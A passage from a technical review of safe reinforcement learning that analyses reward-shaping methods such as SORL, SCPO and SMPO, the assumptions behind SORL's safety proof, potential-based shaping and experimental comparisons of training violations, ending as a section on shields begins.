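SMPO has the most serious problem because its weight is negative above the budget, which turns negative rewards into positive ones. A step reward of −1 becomes +2 at a total cost of 26, +8 at 27 and +26 at 28, so the agent gets more reward with every further violation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing shaped rewards for cycles in which an agent can keep collecting reward without doing the task. A robot that has gone over SMPO's budget in the maze would be in such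 a cycle.

The extra gradient term has the same fault even below the budget. When the reward is negative, the term changes sign and makes costly actions in the next state more likely.

Zhang and Guo describe the weight as multiplying a positive reward and do not discuss negative rewards, which occur in their test tasks. In Safety Gym's goal tasks, the robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses reward for moving away. Once the robot is over budget, SMPO rewards it for moving away from the goal, whether or not that is safer. Despite this fault, SMPO kept the robots' costs close to the budget on these tasks.

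The change suggested for SORL in the previous section would also work here:

shaped reward = r − (1 − weight)|r|

SMPO leaves positive rewards unchanged. A reward of −1 remains −1 when the expected total cost is zero and falls to −4 when that total is 26. As in SORL, a reward of 0 stays at 0 no matter how high the cost is, unless the designer also subtracts the cost itself.

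## What the safety proof assumes, and where it stops

Honari and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the optimal policy for SORL's shaped reward takes safe actions. The theorem compares the worst return an agent can get while staying safe with the best return it can get on the way to a failure. The safety margin Δ is the first return minus the second. If Δ is above zero, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one.

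The proof rests on five premises:

- failure follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state
- task rewards lie in a fixed range, from r_min below zero to r_max above it
- chance plays no part in whether a state counts as a failure
- the safety critic's scores are correct for the current policy
- the shaped reward stays the same while the agent optimises it

Honari and colleagues list the horizon, the range and the absence of chance as assumptions. The proof also assumes that the critic is correct and the reward is fixed, but they do not list these assumptions.

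The theorem describes the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't have while it is learning, so it does not limit violations during training. Δ also does not depend on how many episodes the agent needs to learn that policy.

### The two returns

Suppose the agent has just entered an irrecoverable state. After t more steps, failure is at most H* − t steps away, so a correct critic must give a score of at least γ_safe^(H*−t). With γ_safe = 0.9 and H* = 10, that is 0.35 at the start and 0.9 on the last step. The proof assumes that the agent earns r_max at every step, reduced according to these minimum scores, and then −C at every step forever. If the agent fails after n steps, its return is at most

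r_max · Σ γᵗ(1 − λγ_safe^(H*−t)) − Cγⁿ/(1 − γ)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1. The best unsafe return is the largest value for any n up to H*.

On the safe side, the agent earns r_min at every step. Since even a safe action can have a high score under a reckless policy, the proof allows for scores as high as γ_safe, which gives

worst safe return = λγ_safe · r_min/(1 − γ)

The SORL paper has no worked example. The table below applies its formulas to rewards between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.99, γ_safe = 0.9, H* = 10 and C = 1.22, just above the penalty bound.

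| Critic weight λ | Worst safe return | Best unsafe return | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | −100.8 | 100.8 |
| 0.5 | −45 | −103.6 | 58.6 |
| 1 | −90 | −106.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.19 | −107.1 | −107.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −180 | −111.9 | −68.1 |

The condition holds for any λ below about 1.19, and the margin is largest when the critic has almost no influence. Raising λ by 1 lowers the best unsafe return by only 5.6 but lowers the worst safe return by 90. In this example, then, the guarantee comes from the failure penalty, and the critic term only reduces the margin. The weight of 2 in the earlier examples fails the condition, so the theorem doesn't cover that agent, although it may still be safe.

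SORL removes negative rewards where the agent is safe. This caused trouble earlier, but it provides most of the margin at small λ. With the original rewards, the worst safe return would be −100 and the margin would be only 0.8.

The guarantee also requires subtracting the penalty C at every step after the failure, which SORL's pseudocode does not do. With a single penalty of 1.22, an agent could collect reward for nearly 10 steps before failing and end with a return of 8.5, while the worst safe return is at most 0. No value of λ satisfies the condition in that case.

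### A gap in the bound

The proof assumes that an agent heading for failure does best by earning r_max at every step. This is wrong once λQ_safe exceeds 1, because a positive task reward then produces a negative shaped reward, and a larger task reward lowers it further. The agent would do better with a task reward of 0, so the printed formula underestimates the best unsafe return.

In the example above, this matters only for λ above 1.11, and correcting it lowers the limit only from 1.1934 to 1.1926. It matters more when negative rewards are close to zero. With rewards between −0.05 and 1, C = 0.162 and λ = 3.4, the printed formula gives a Δ of about +0.9, but the corrected value is about −0.6. A program using the printed formula would accept a weight that the proof doesn't support.

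### Δ as a measure of aggressiveness

Honari and colleagues use Δ to set how aggressive the agent is. They write that the closer Δ is to zero, the more the algorithm puts performance ahead of safety. In the table, however, a smaller Δ goes with a larger λ, so a designer who lowers Δ to get a more aggressive agent would strengthen the critic's effect on the reward. With these discount factors, a moderate increase in λ raises Δ only if the largest reward is more than about 16 times the size of the most negative one.

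The SORL paper reports that performance changed significantly when Δ changed by around 50, which corresponds to a change in λ of about 0.6 in the example. The experiments also included negative values of Δ, for which the theorem provides no guarantee. Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, reached higher returns with fewer violations under aggressive settings, while the four-legged Ant did better under cautious ones. A positive Δ is therefore a poor guide to how many failures to expect during training.

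### Objections to the fixed horizon

SORL's setting of H* = 10 would be too small for the braking car, which needs 28. If the designer computes C using H* = 10 anyway, Δ at λ = 1 is −15 instead of +16. Beyond 79 steps, no λ works with C = 1.22, because the agent can collect too much reward before the penalty starts.

Sue and colleagues object to this assumption and name both SORL and SMBPO as methods that depend on it. They point out that a fixed penalty fades with discounting, which blurs the difference in value between safe and irrecoverable states. Their own safety reward is positive outside the unsafe states, and at a failure on step t it is

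−1/(γᵗ(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.99, this penalty is 100 at the start of an episode, 273 at step 100 and about 15,200 at step 500. Its value discounted back to the start is always 100. The optimal value is then positive in every safe state and negative in every irrecoverable one, no matter how long the failure takes to happen.

This removes the need for H*, but it requires a maximum episode length, because the penalty grows without limit. The agent also has to know the current time step. Failures late in an episode bring back the numerical problems of very large penalties. Adding a task reward to this safety reward could also change the signs of the values, so Sue and colleagues train a separate safety agent that never sees the task reward.

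*When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead penalises the irrecoverable state itself. Its algorithm, PAINT, gives any action leading to an irreversible state a reward slightly below the lowest task reward. Because the penalty applies when the agent enters that state rather than at the later failure, its size doesn't depend on H*. But PAINT needs labels for which states are irreversible. To reduce the labelling, it uses binary search to find where a trajectory became irreversible, which takes about 10 labels for 1,000 steps.

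### Objections to the range and to determinism

Because SORL estimates the reward range from experience, C may be too small until the agent has encountered the highest and lowest rewards. When C rises, the crashes already in the buffer keep their old, smaller penalties.

The assumption about chance is weaker than the proof needs. It requires only that each state is definitely a failure or definitely not one, so the agent's movement between states can still be random. But the proof relies on every action leading either to a safe state, from which the agent can stay safe forever, or to certain failure within H* steps. It doesn't cover an action that could do either, such as braking on an icy road, which might leave a car safe 95% of the time and irrecoverable 5% of the time. Thomas and colleagues assume deterministic movement outright. They add that determinism makes safety essentially trivial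 when the agent can keep a separate value for every state, so the difficulty in their setting comes from continuous states and actions.

### How much the proof depends on the critic

In the worked example, the guarantee hardly depends on how accurate the critic is. If the critic makes its most dangerous mistake and scores every irrecoverable state at 0, the best unsafe return is −100.8 for every λ, and the limit on λ falls only from 1.19 to 1.12. If λ is at most 1, the condition holds for any fixed scores between 0 and 1, even random ones, because the worst safe return cannot fall below −100. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an accurate critic to an inaccurate one, though an accurate critic may still make the agent learn faster or crash less in training.

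Errors matter more for methods that compare predicted cost with a limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic can be wrong about the size of its values as long as it ranks actions correctly, but a cost critic that underestimates cost can let an unsafe policy pass. It therefore trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus k standard deviations. With a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1 and k = 2, the estimate becomes 0.4. The higher estimate excludes more unsafe policies, but also some safe ones.

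Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee no longer applies once the learned values differ from the optimal ones. In theory, a threshold of 0 separates safe states from irrecoverable ones, but in their simulated car task they used 67, which they found through a parameter search.

### A reward that moves

The theorem treats the shaped reward as fixed, but in SORL it changes with the policy, because the critic's scores do.

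A correct critic can keep a bad policy in place. Suppose every safe step has a task reward of −1, and the agent currently enters an unsafe state whenever it can. The critic scores a safe step followed by a crash at 0.9² = 0.81. With λ = 2, the shaped reward for the safe step is −1.62, so staying safe forever would return −162. Crashing at once returns −122, with C = 1.22 at every step. Because crashing has the higher return, the agent keeps doing it, and the critic's high scores remain correct.

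With λ = 1, staying safe returns −81, which is still better than crashing, so the agent stops crashing. The critic's scores then fall to 0, and safe steps are no longer penalized. The limit on λ is meant to prevent the critic's penalties for the current policy from making the return for staying safe lower than the return for failure.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* calls for researchers to report three kinds of safety separately: whether shaping preserves the intended optimum, whether learning stays stable while the reward changes, and whether the source of the signal stays accurate as the policy moves into new states. SORL's theorem concerns only the first of these.

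#### Rewards from old critics

SORL never updates a stored reward, so its buffer mixes rewards from many versions of the safety critic. Suppose a harmless step has a task reward of +1, and the safety critic scored it at 0.5 when half of its copies were stored and at 0.1 when the other half were. With λ = 2, the stored rewards are 0 and 0.8, and the reward critic learns their average, 0.4. If the current safety critic scores the step at 0, the correct shaped reward is 1.

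Adaptive SORL recomputes the shaped rewards with the current safety critics, so all transitions in a batch follow the same rule. This adds little computation, because the algorithm only has to run the safety critics on the batch. But the rule changes with the next update to the safety critics, so the reward critic's target still shifts during training.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as another compromise, keeping the shaping rule fixed for a period, then updating it and either emptying the buffer or giving old transitions less weight. This makes the target steadier but wastes experience, which is a serious loss for a safety method because some of that experience came from crashes. The review found no controlled study of which option works best.

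### The bridge the agent never crosses

If the critic underestimates the risk of a dangerous action, the agent takes the action and crashes, and the crash data corrects the critic. The error can last when the critic overestimates the risk of a safe action, because the agent avoids the action and doesn't find out that it is safe.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal over a bridge, in 10 steps worth +1 each, or by a detour of 15 steps worth +0.5 each. The bridge is safe, but the robot once fell from a similar-looking ledge, so the critic scores each step on the bridge at 0.6. With λ = 2, each of those steps has a shaped reward of −0.2. Ignoring discounting, the shaped return is −2 for the bridge and 7.5 for the detour, although the bridge's true return is 10.

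If the robot chooses between the two routes the way soft actor-critic chooses between actions, at a temperature of 1, it takes the bridge about once in 13,000 trips. With a correct score of 0, it would take the bridge on 92% of trips. Because it almost never crosses, it collects almost no data that could lower the score. Taking one step onto the bridge and turning back doesn't help much, because the critic can learn that this step is harmless but learns nothing about the next one.

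A smaller critic weight would break the loop. With λ = 0.5, the bridge is worth 7, only slightly less than the detour, and the robot crosses it on 38% of trips. The critic soon learns that the bridge is safe. But with the same weight, the robot would also cross a dangerous bridge more often.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed this kind of over-caution in Island Navigation, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. They trained a deep Q-network with a failure penalty and no safety critic. After early failures, its value estimates were low for every state, even those far from water. The agent stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended. A second agent, which also received its distance from the nearest water as an input, explored more of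 the island and learned the task.

That distance is usually unknown, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps away the next failure is and give the prediction to the policy as an extra input. They leave the reward unchanged, so a wrong prediction doesn't directly make a safe route look worthless. In four tasks, including driving and handling a pen with a robot hand, agents with this input learned faster and were safer during training than the same algorithms without it.

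This over-caution hurts performance because the best safe route often runs close to danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey) gives the example of a grid with a volcanic crater. The shortest path to the treasure takes 4 moves and passes beside the crater, where one wrong move is fatal. After a few failures there, the agent may settle on a path of 8 moves, even though the short path is safe with the right moves.

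### Ways to correct an overcautious critic

One response is to allow more risk at the start, as Zhang and Guo do with the loose early budget described in the previous section. They also cap the critic's prediction at the budget, so at the start of an episode an overestimate can reduce a positive reward to zero but cannot make it negative. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) loosens the constraint on unsafe transitions early in training and tightens it later. It reports better performance than competing methods at the same final cost limit.

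Sootla and colleagues propose the opposite schedule, starting with a very strict budget and relaxing it gradually, because they hypothesise that an agent quickly learns to recognise extremely unsafe actions. The choice depends on where training takes place. In a simulator, a loose start lets the agent learn about the bridge with little harm. On a real robot, the violations it causes may do more damage than a long detour.

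Uncertainty estimates are more selective, because they encourage the agent to explore only where the critic is unsure. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a variant of soft actor-critic a separate exploration policy that is used only to gather data. This policy shifts the agent's actions towards those with a high optimistic estimate of reward. When the optimistic estimate of cost is above the safety limit, it also favours actions with a lower estimate.

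For the bridge, an estimate of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.5 would give an optimistic value of 0.1. With λ = 2, a step on the bridge would then be worth 0.8 to the exploring robot, so the whole bridge would be worth 8 and the detour 7.5. SORL does the reverse by taking the higher of two critics' scores, so any disagreement between them makes the bridge less attractive.

Optimism is dangerous if the critic's prediction is correct. Wendl and colleagues can use it because their agent has a cautious backup policy. They found that with too little optimism, the agent did not expand the region known to be safe, and with too much, it spent its time exploring instead of earning reward.

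Another option is to ignore the critic in states that are clearly safe. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) notes that a critic may reject actions even in states where no available action leads to failure, which slows learning most when rewards are rare. Its method first checks whether the state is safe. On the bridge, this would work only if the check classified the bridge as safe when the critic did not.

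Recomputing stored rewards does not solve this problem, because it applies the current score to old experience. If that score is wrong and no new crossings arrive, every recomputed reward is wrong in the same way.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a way to add a signal to the reward and proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates their result. They were addressing a problem that Randløv and Alstrøm had run into a year earlier, when they rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles to collect the extra reward.

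Potential-based shaping avoids such loops. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each step. An agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back.

A safety critic could supply the potential Φ, for example as −10 times the average danger score in a state. Firm ground with a score of 0.1 then has a potential of −1, and a ledge with a score of 0.5 has a potential of −5. At γ = 0.99, stepping onto the ledge adds −3.95 to the reward and stepping back adds +4.01. After discounting, the two steps together add 0.02, the same as standing still on firm ground for two steps.

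Over a whole run, the terms cancel in the same way, and every policy that starts in state s₀ receives the same total of −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any fixed potential with a limited range, even if the danger scores used to compute it are wrong.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot make an unsafe optimum safe. If a shortcut with a 25% chance of a crash is optimal under the task reward, adding F leaves it optimal.

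The method could still be useful once a failure penalty has made the optimal policy safe. F would lower the reward as soon as the agent steps onto the ledge, before value updates have carried the penalty back from the crash. In the simplest form of Q-learning, adding F has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ. The agent would begin with low values for dangerous states and could still correct them through experience. Overestimating the bridge's danger would not change which route is best, though the robot might take longer to find that route.

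The totals cancel only if the potential is 0 at every final state, including a crash. If the last state before a crash has a potential of −9, the crash itself adds +9 to the reward. This bonus only repays what the agent lost on the way into danger, but it looks alarming in a safety method and could mislead a learner whose values are inaccurate. If the designer instead gives the crash a potential of −10, the effect is an additional failure penalty of 9.9.

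A learned potential also changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the ranking of policies stays the same if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. When the algorithm reuses stored transitions, it must not combine an old value for one state with a recomputed value for the other, because the terms would no longer cancel. It can recompute both with the current critic, which gives a valid shaping reward for that critic, but the learner's reward then keeps changing as the critic does.

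None of these results guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed deep reinforcement learning performance, although the constant makes no difference in the idealised theory. Honari and colleagues compared SORL with soft actor-critic plus a failure penalty, but did not test that penalty together with a danger potential.

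## Experiments on violations and reward during training

SORL's safety theorem applies to the optimal policy, so only experiments can show how often an agent fails while learning. The measured rates depend heavily on how researchers count failures.

### Ways to count failures

The simplest measure is the failure rate, the share of episodes in which the agent fails. Another is the cumulative number of violations since training began. Suppose agents A and B each train for 1,000 episodes. Agent A fails in half of its first 100 episodes and in 1% of the rest, for a total of 59 failures. Agent B fails in 5% of episodes throughout, for a total of 50. By the end of training, A fails one-fifth as often as B, but it has failed more times in total.

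When a failure ends the episode, two agents with the same failure rate per episode can have different total numbers of failures. Suppose both train for 100,000 steps, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and half of all episodes end in failure. An agent that fails after 100 steps on average completes about 182 episodes and fails 91 times. One that fails after 900 steps completes about 105 episodes and fails 53 times.

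Zhang and colleagues report the share of unsafe steps in test episodes and over the whole training run. In their Stabilization task, a cart must keep a pole upright without letting it tilt or swing too fast. An agent with no safety method was unsafe on 12.89% of test steps and 20.01% of training steps. Recovery RL, which hands control to a second policy when the predicted risk is high, was unsafe on 0.10% of test steps and 16.63% of training steps. This reduced the share of unsafe steps by 99% in testing but only 17% in training.

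When an agent can continue after a violation, researchers usually compare its average cost per episode with a budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low average can hide frequent or large overruns. On a task with a four-legged robot, an agent called A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 units each time. Another, Safe AD, exceeded its budget in 36% of episodes, by about 6 units. Averaged over all episodes, the excess was about 2.2 units for both. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on operations research problems, plots violations of each constraint separately during training, which can reveal an agent that meets one limit by breaking another.

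Researchers can also plot the return against the number of violations so far, which shows how much the agent has learned per failure. This is useful for a robot that needs a repair after every fall. The plot leaves out training time, so an agent that fails rarely because it learns very slowly can still look good.

### SORL on seven simulated robots

Honari and colleagues tested SORL on seven simulated tasks. In four of them, a robot (Cheetah, Ant, Hopper or Walker2D) must move forward quickly without falling or exceeding a speed limit. In two others, an Ant robot or a drone must follow a circular path while staying inside a region narrower than the circle. In the last, a robot hand must turn an egg to a target position without crushing it by pressing with more than 20 newtons.

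Every violation ended the episode, and the robots received no bonus for staying upright. Such a bonus rewards safety directly, so even an agent with no safety method would learn to avoid falls. Removing it makes the test harder, but the task reward still favours safety. A robot that earns 1.5 per step and falls at step 200 of 1,000 loses 1,200 points. An agent that falls less often therefore tends to have a higher return, so violations and return are not independent measures.

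SORL had six rivals, all built on soft actor-critic with the same general settings:

- a standard Lagrangian method
- RCPO, which subtracts a learned multiple of the cost from the reward
- RSPO, a Lagrangian method that gradually reduces the weight of its cost term to zero
- SQRL, which rejects actions that its safety critic scores as too risky
- a model-free version of Recovery RL
- SAC+C, which is soft actor-critic with only the fixed failure penalty

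On two of the tasks, SORL had the highest return and the lowest failure rate during training. On three more, it failed significantly less often than the other methods, with a comparable return. On the remaining two, it had consistently higher returns and a failure rate close to the lowest.

Honari and colleagues present these results as curves and scatter plots, with no table of failure counts. The scatter plots rescale returns and failure rates within each task, so they show how the methods rank but not how much their original failure rates differ. The curves show the mean and variance over several random seeds, but the paper doesn't give the number of seeds.

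The experiments also omitted pre-training for every algorithm. Without it, SQRL starts by screening actions with an untrained critic. The comparison is fair for a robot that must learn from scratch, and no failures go uncounted during pre-training. It doesn't show which method is safer when a simulator is available for pre-training, the situation SQRL was designed for.

### What the critic adds to a fixed penalty

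SAC+C is the most informative comparison because it uses the same learning algorithm and formula for C as SORL but has no safety critic. If SORL failed less often than all the other methods on five tasks, it also failed less often than SAC+C on those five. This is the paper's best evidence that the critic helps, but two other differences between SORL and SAC+C could explain part of the gap.

SORL also removes negative task rewards where the agent is safe, which by itself gives the agent less reason to end an episode early. The paper does not include a run of SORL with λ = 0, which would separate the two explanations by keeping this change and switching the critic off.

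The penalty in SAC+C may also have been too small. If SAC+C applied C only once, as SORL's pseudocode does, its penalty was about a hundred times too small at γ = 0.99. The experiment would then show that a critic improves on a very small penalty, but a designer would want to know whether it also improves on a penalty of the right size, which is much easier to add than two extra networks.

### Tuning the safety margin

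Honari and colleagues chose the safety margin Δ separately for each task. They compared negative values of Δ (around −100 and −50) with large positive ones (around 500 and 300) on Walker2D and Ant, and plotted the return against the number of violations. Walker2D did better at the lower settings and Ant at the higher ones. The Ant robot on the circular path also needed a higher setting. They suggest that the robots' dynamics and constraints may explain the difference.

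If a lower Δ meant a larger λ here, as in the earlier worked example, then Walker2D did better with a strong critic and Ant with a weak one. The Ant result would then be evidence against the critic, or at least against its accuracy on that robot.

The designer cannot tell in advance which setting a new robot needs, and finding it by trial causes failures. If a designer tries five values of Δ with three runs each, and every run has 200 failures, the published curve for the best value shows 200 failures per run, but the search has caused 3,000. In a simulator, these failures only use computing time. On a real robot, the failures during tuning would outnumber the ones the method is meant to prevent.

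### SCPO and SMPO against a cost budget

SCPO and SMPO allow the agent to continue after a violation, so their results are not directly comparable with SORL's. *SCPO* tests its algorithm on four tasks in which a simulated ball rolls around a plane, with four random seeds per task and 250 steps per episode. In Circle, the ball must circle quickly without leaving a zone, and in Run it must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In Gather, it collects blue balls and avoids red ones, and in Reach it chases a target among obstacles.

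| Task | Cost limit per episode | Exponent k | Cost weight β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Run | 25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reach | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Gather | 0.2 | 4 | 15 |

The limits describe very different kinds of safety. The ball may spend a tenth of its time outside the zone in Circle, but it may touch a red ball only once every five episodes on average in Gather.

The experiments compared SCPO with CPO and three other constrained methods. SCPO's cost fell below the limit sooner than theirs, and was lower and less variable throughout training. Its final return was similar on most tasks and clearly higher in Gather. In Circle and Reach, β was 0, so the agent received no direct penalty for cost, and the only safety signal came from multiplying the reward by the critic's score. These two tasks therefore isolate the effect of reward scaling better than the others in the study.

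The comparison has some weaknesses. SCPO ran in a different software library from the other methods and builds on a different policy update, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. SCPO's agent also observes how much of its budget it has used. In a separate test on Run, an agent with this information learned faster than one without it. It accelerated and then held a constant speed, while the other agent sped up and later slowed down. Some of SCPO's advantage could therefore come from this extra input, which any of the other methods could also use.

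Zhang and Guo tested SMPO on six Safety Gym tasks, in which a point-shaped or car-like robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. Each agent trained for 10 million steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 per episode. The results are averages over three runs.

SMPO kept its cost close to the budget on all six tasks. It earned more reward than a Lagrangian version of PPO and a version of CPQ adapted for the experiments to learn from new experience instead of a fixed dataset, both of which also stayed roughly within the budget. Plain PPO and CPO earned more reward than SMPO on some tasks, but both went far over the budget on every task.

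An agent can meet this budget and still commit many violations. Ten million steps make 10,000 full episodes, so an agent that stays exactly at its limit accumulates 250,000 units of cost during training. That may be acceptable if a violation means brushing against a soft obstacle. A SORL agent in the same setting would commit at most 10,000 violations in 10,000 episodes, because each violation ends the episode.

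Most of SMPO's extra components affected reward more than safety. Without the term that discourages high cost predictions, the agent earned less reward for much of training but ended at a similar level. On one task, its cost also took longer to settle. Zhang and Guo varied the base b of the reward weight. One unit above the budget, the weight is −1 at b = 2 and −3 at b = 4. Higher values of b kept the agent closer to its limit and slightly reduced its reward.

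None of the ablations removes the safety critic. A version that weighted the reward only by the cost so far would show whether predicting future cost helps. This matters especially for SMPO, because past cost probably dominates its weight.

### A common test from 2023

Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own algorithm than into tuning the ones they compare it with. In a 2023 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by running all methods in one toolkit with the same learning algorithm, network settings and cost limit, though one of the methods, USL, was their own.

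None of the main methods in the evaluation changes the reward, but several use a safety critic as a penalty in the policy's objective, which is similar to subtracting it from the reward. The Lagrangian method multiplies the critic's prediction by a learned weight. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) learns a separate weight for every state. USL uses a fixed weight of 5 whenever the prediction exceeds 0.1, then corrects the chosen action in up to 20 small steps before the agent carries it out.

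The next table shows the percentage of unsafe steps in testing and over all of training on five of the six tasks, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | No safety method: test / training | Lagrangian: test / training | FAC: test / training | USL: test / training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 95.34 / 62.56 | 27.17 / 8.01 | 1.07 / 1.85 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Stabilization | 12.89 / 20.01 | 0.03 / 9.05 | 0.02 / 2.07 | 0.00 / 1.77 |
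| PathTracking | 48.40 / 42.22 | 5.77 / 12.18 | 6.33 / 11.92 | 0.17 / 5.36 |
| PandaPush | 12.56 / 12.35 | 6.28 / 10.37 | 3.48 / 4.28 | 0.17 / 1.56 |
| SafeDriving | 3.81 / 6.22 | 1.85 / 2.33 | 0.66 / 1.30 | 0.85 / 1.30 |

Training figures can also make a method look safer than it is. In SpeedLimit, the Lagrangian agent was unsafe on an average of 8% of steps during training but on 27% in testing, by which time its policy had become much worse. The result varied widely between seeds.

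USL's separate stages help to show the effect of a critic-based penalty alone. In SpeedLimit, where a four-legged robot must not run too fast, the fixed penalty without action correction left 5.05% of test steps unsafe, compared with 27.17% for the Lagrangian method, and earned a higher return (1,016 against 897). Adding the correction reduced unsafe steps to 0.63%. A fixed weight on a safety critic can therefore beat a learned one, at least on this task, but it did not bring violations close to zero without the action correction.

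Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary reward penalties of several sizes in Stabilization. They cited the results as evidence that a fixed penalty is an awkward way to balance safety and performance.

### Zero violations as the target

More recent work aims for zero violations. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared their algorithm with ten others on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They set the cost limit to zero and trained each agent for 20 million steps, with five seeds. Their algorithm requires each policy update to achieve 75% of the largest cost reduction available in one small step, and leaves the rest of the step for improving reward.

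The experiments measure the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no violation, and the safe reward, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. Safety probability and average cost can rank methods differently. In Car Push, where a car pushes a box past hazards, SB-TRPO had a lower average cost than RCPO (14 versus 19), but a smaller share of its episodes were free of violations (71% versus 81%).

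Safe reward is flawed when returns are negative, because a violation then raises the score to zero. In Point Push, RCPO's average return was −0.57, but scoring its unsafe episodes as zero raised its safe reward to −0.48. Wagner and colleagues mark negative values and do not count them as successes.

RCPO is the reward-penalty method in their comparison. The next table gives its safe reward and safety probability at two cost limits.

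| Task | RCPO, limit 0 | RCPO, limit 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 10 / 0.90 | 9.4 / 0.61 | 7.5 / 0.99 |
| Point Push | −0.48 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Point Goal | −0.01 / 0.85 | 1.0 / 0.71 | 1.6 / 0.68 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 7.0 / 0.67 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 0.98 |

With a limit of zero violations per episode, RCPO was fairly safe on the two middle tasks but achieved nothing useful. Raising the limit to 15 gave it some success on those tasks but also led to more unsafe episodes. In Swimmer Velocity, no episodes were safe with the limit of 15, because an agent that may break the speed limit 15 times per episode has no reason to avoid doing so.

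Wagner and colleagues explain why a cost limit of zero is hard for multiplier methods. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the multiplier can never decrease. If it starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it rises too high, the agent stays too cautious permanently.

Another experiment added learned critics to SB-TRPO, whose main version has none and estimates future reward and cost from complete episodes. At the same setting, adding critics raised the safe reward in Car Goal from 1.4 to 5.9 but lowered the safety probability from 0.66 to 0.40. After a small adjustment to make the agent more careful, the version with critics had a safe reward of 2.3 and a safety probability of 0.62, close to the version without them. Each round of updates took about 30 times as long with critics. Because these critics guide the policy update rather than alter the reward, the result doesn't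 apply directly to SORL. It does show that when complete episodes are available, a critic may not improve results enough to justify the extra computing time.

After training, even SB-TRPO had violations in 21% to 34% of episodes on the four pushing and goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining it with a safeguard during use. They assume that training takes place in a simulator and do not try to limit violations there.

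### Unreliable penalties and small samples

Reward penalties can also give very different results from one run to the next. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained a deep Q-network on r − νc, with a learned multiplier ν, to control simulated systems while acting as rarely as possible. On a quadrotor, the violation rate was 35% for the best saved version of the agent and 59% for the final version. A hard override on the agent's actions had no violations, by construction.

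On a pendulum, the final violation rate averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. That is nearly the largest standard deviation possible with this average, so some runs must have violated the constraint almost all the time and others almost never. An average over three or four such runs would depend mostly on chance.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. On its benchmark of eight simulated tasks, uncertainty shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the study used ten. By this standard, SCPO's four seeds and SMPO's three are too few for small differences to be reliable.

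CRAX runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks, which makes ten runs of 500 million steps practical. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods, including one that subtracts the cost from the reward. No method was best on every task. Neither CRAX nor the comparison by Wagner and colleagues includes SORL, SCPO or SMPO, so the evidence for these three comes mainly from the researchers who proposed them.

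All of the tasks in those studies are simulated. Bührer and colleagues drove a wheeled robot through a real room, but the failures it had to learn from had already happened in simulation.

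## Shields, action filters and recovery policies

SORL's critic lowers the reward for a risky action after the agent has taken it, whereas a shield checks the action beforehand and can block it. The earliest shields need a model of the environment, but many newer ones use the same kind of learned safety critic as SORL.

### A formal shield on a small grid

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time, such as "never touch the wall". The method also needs an abstract model, which lists the possible outcomes of each action and omits details irrelevant to the rule. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action, an opponent picks the worst outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.

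Suppose a robot drives along a row of grid cells towards a wall, at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can brake, hold its speed or speed up by 1, and then it moves at its new speed. Braking lowers the speed by 2 on a dry floor and by 1 on a slippery one, and the opponent chooses whether the floor is dry or slippery.

The algorithm works backwards from the crash. It first marks the states in which the opponent can force a crash on the next move: speed 2 with no free cells ahead, and speed 3 with one or none. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking on a slippery floor leaves the robot at speed 2 with no free cells. That state is already marked, so the algorithm also marks speed 3 with two free cells. Another pass marks no new states. From every unmarked state, the robot can avoid the wall forever. The shield allows an action only if its worst outcome is an unmarked state.

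The next table gives the smallest number of free cells at which the shield allows each action.

| Speed | Brake | Hold | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
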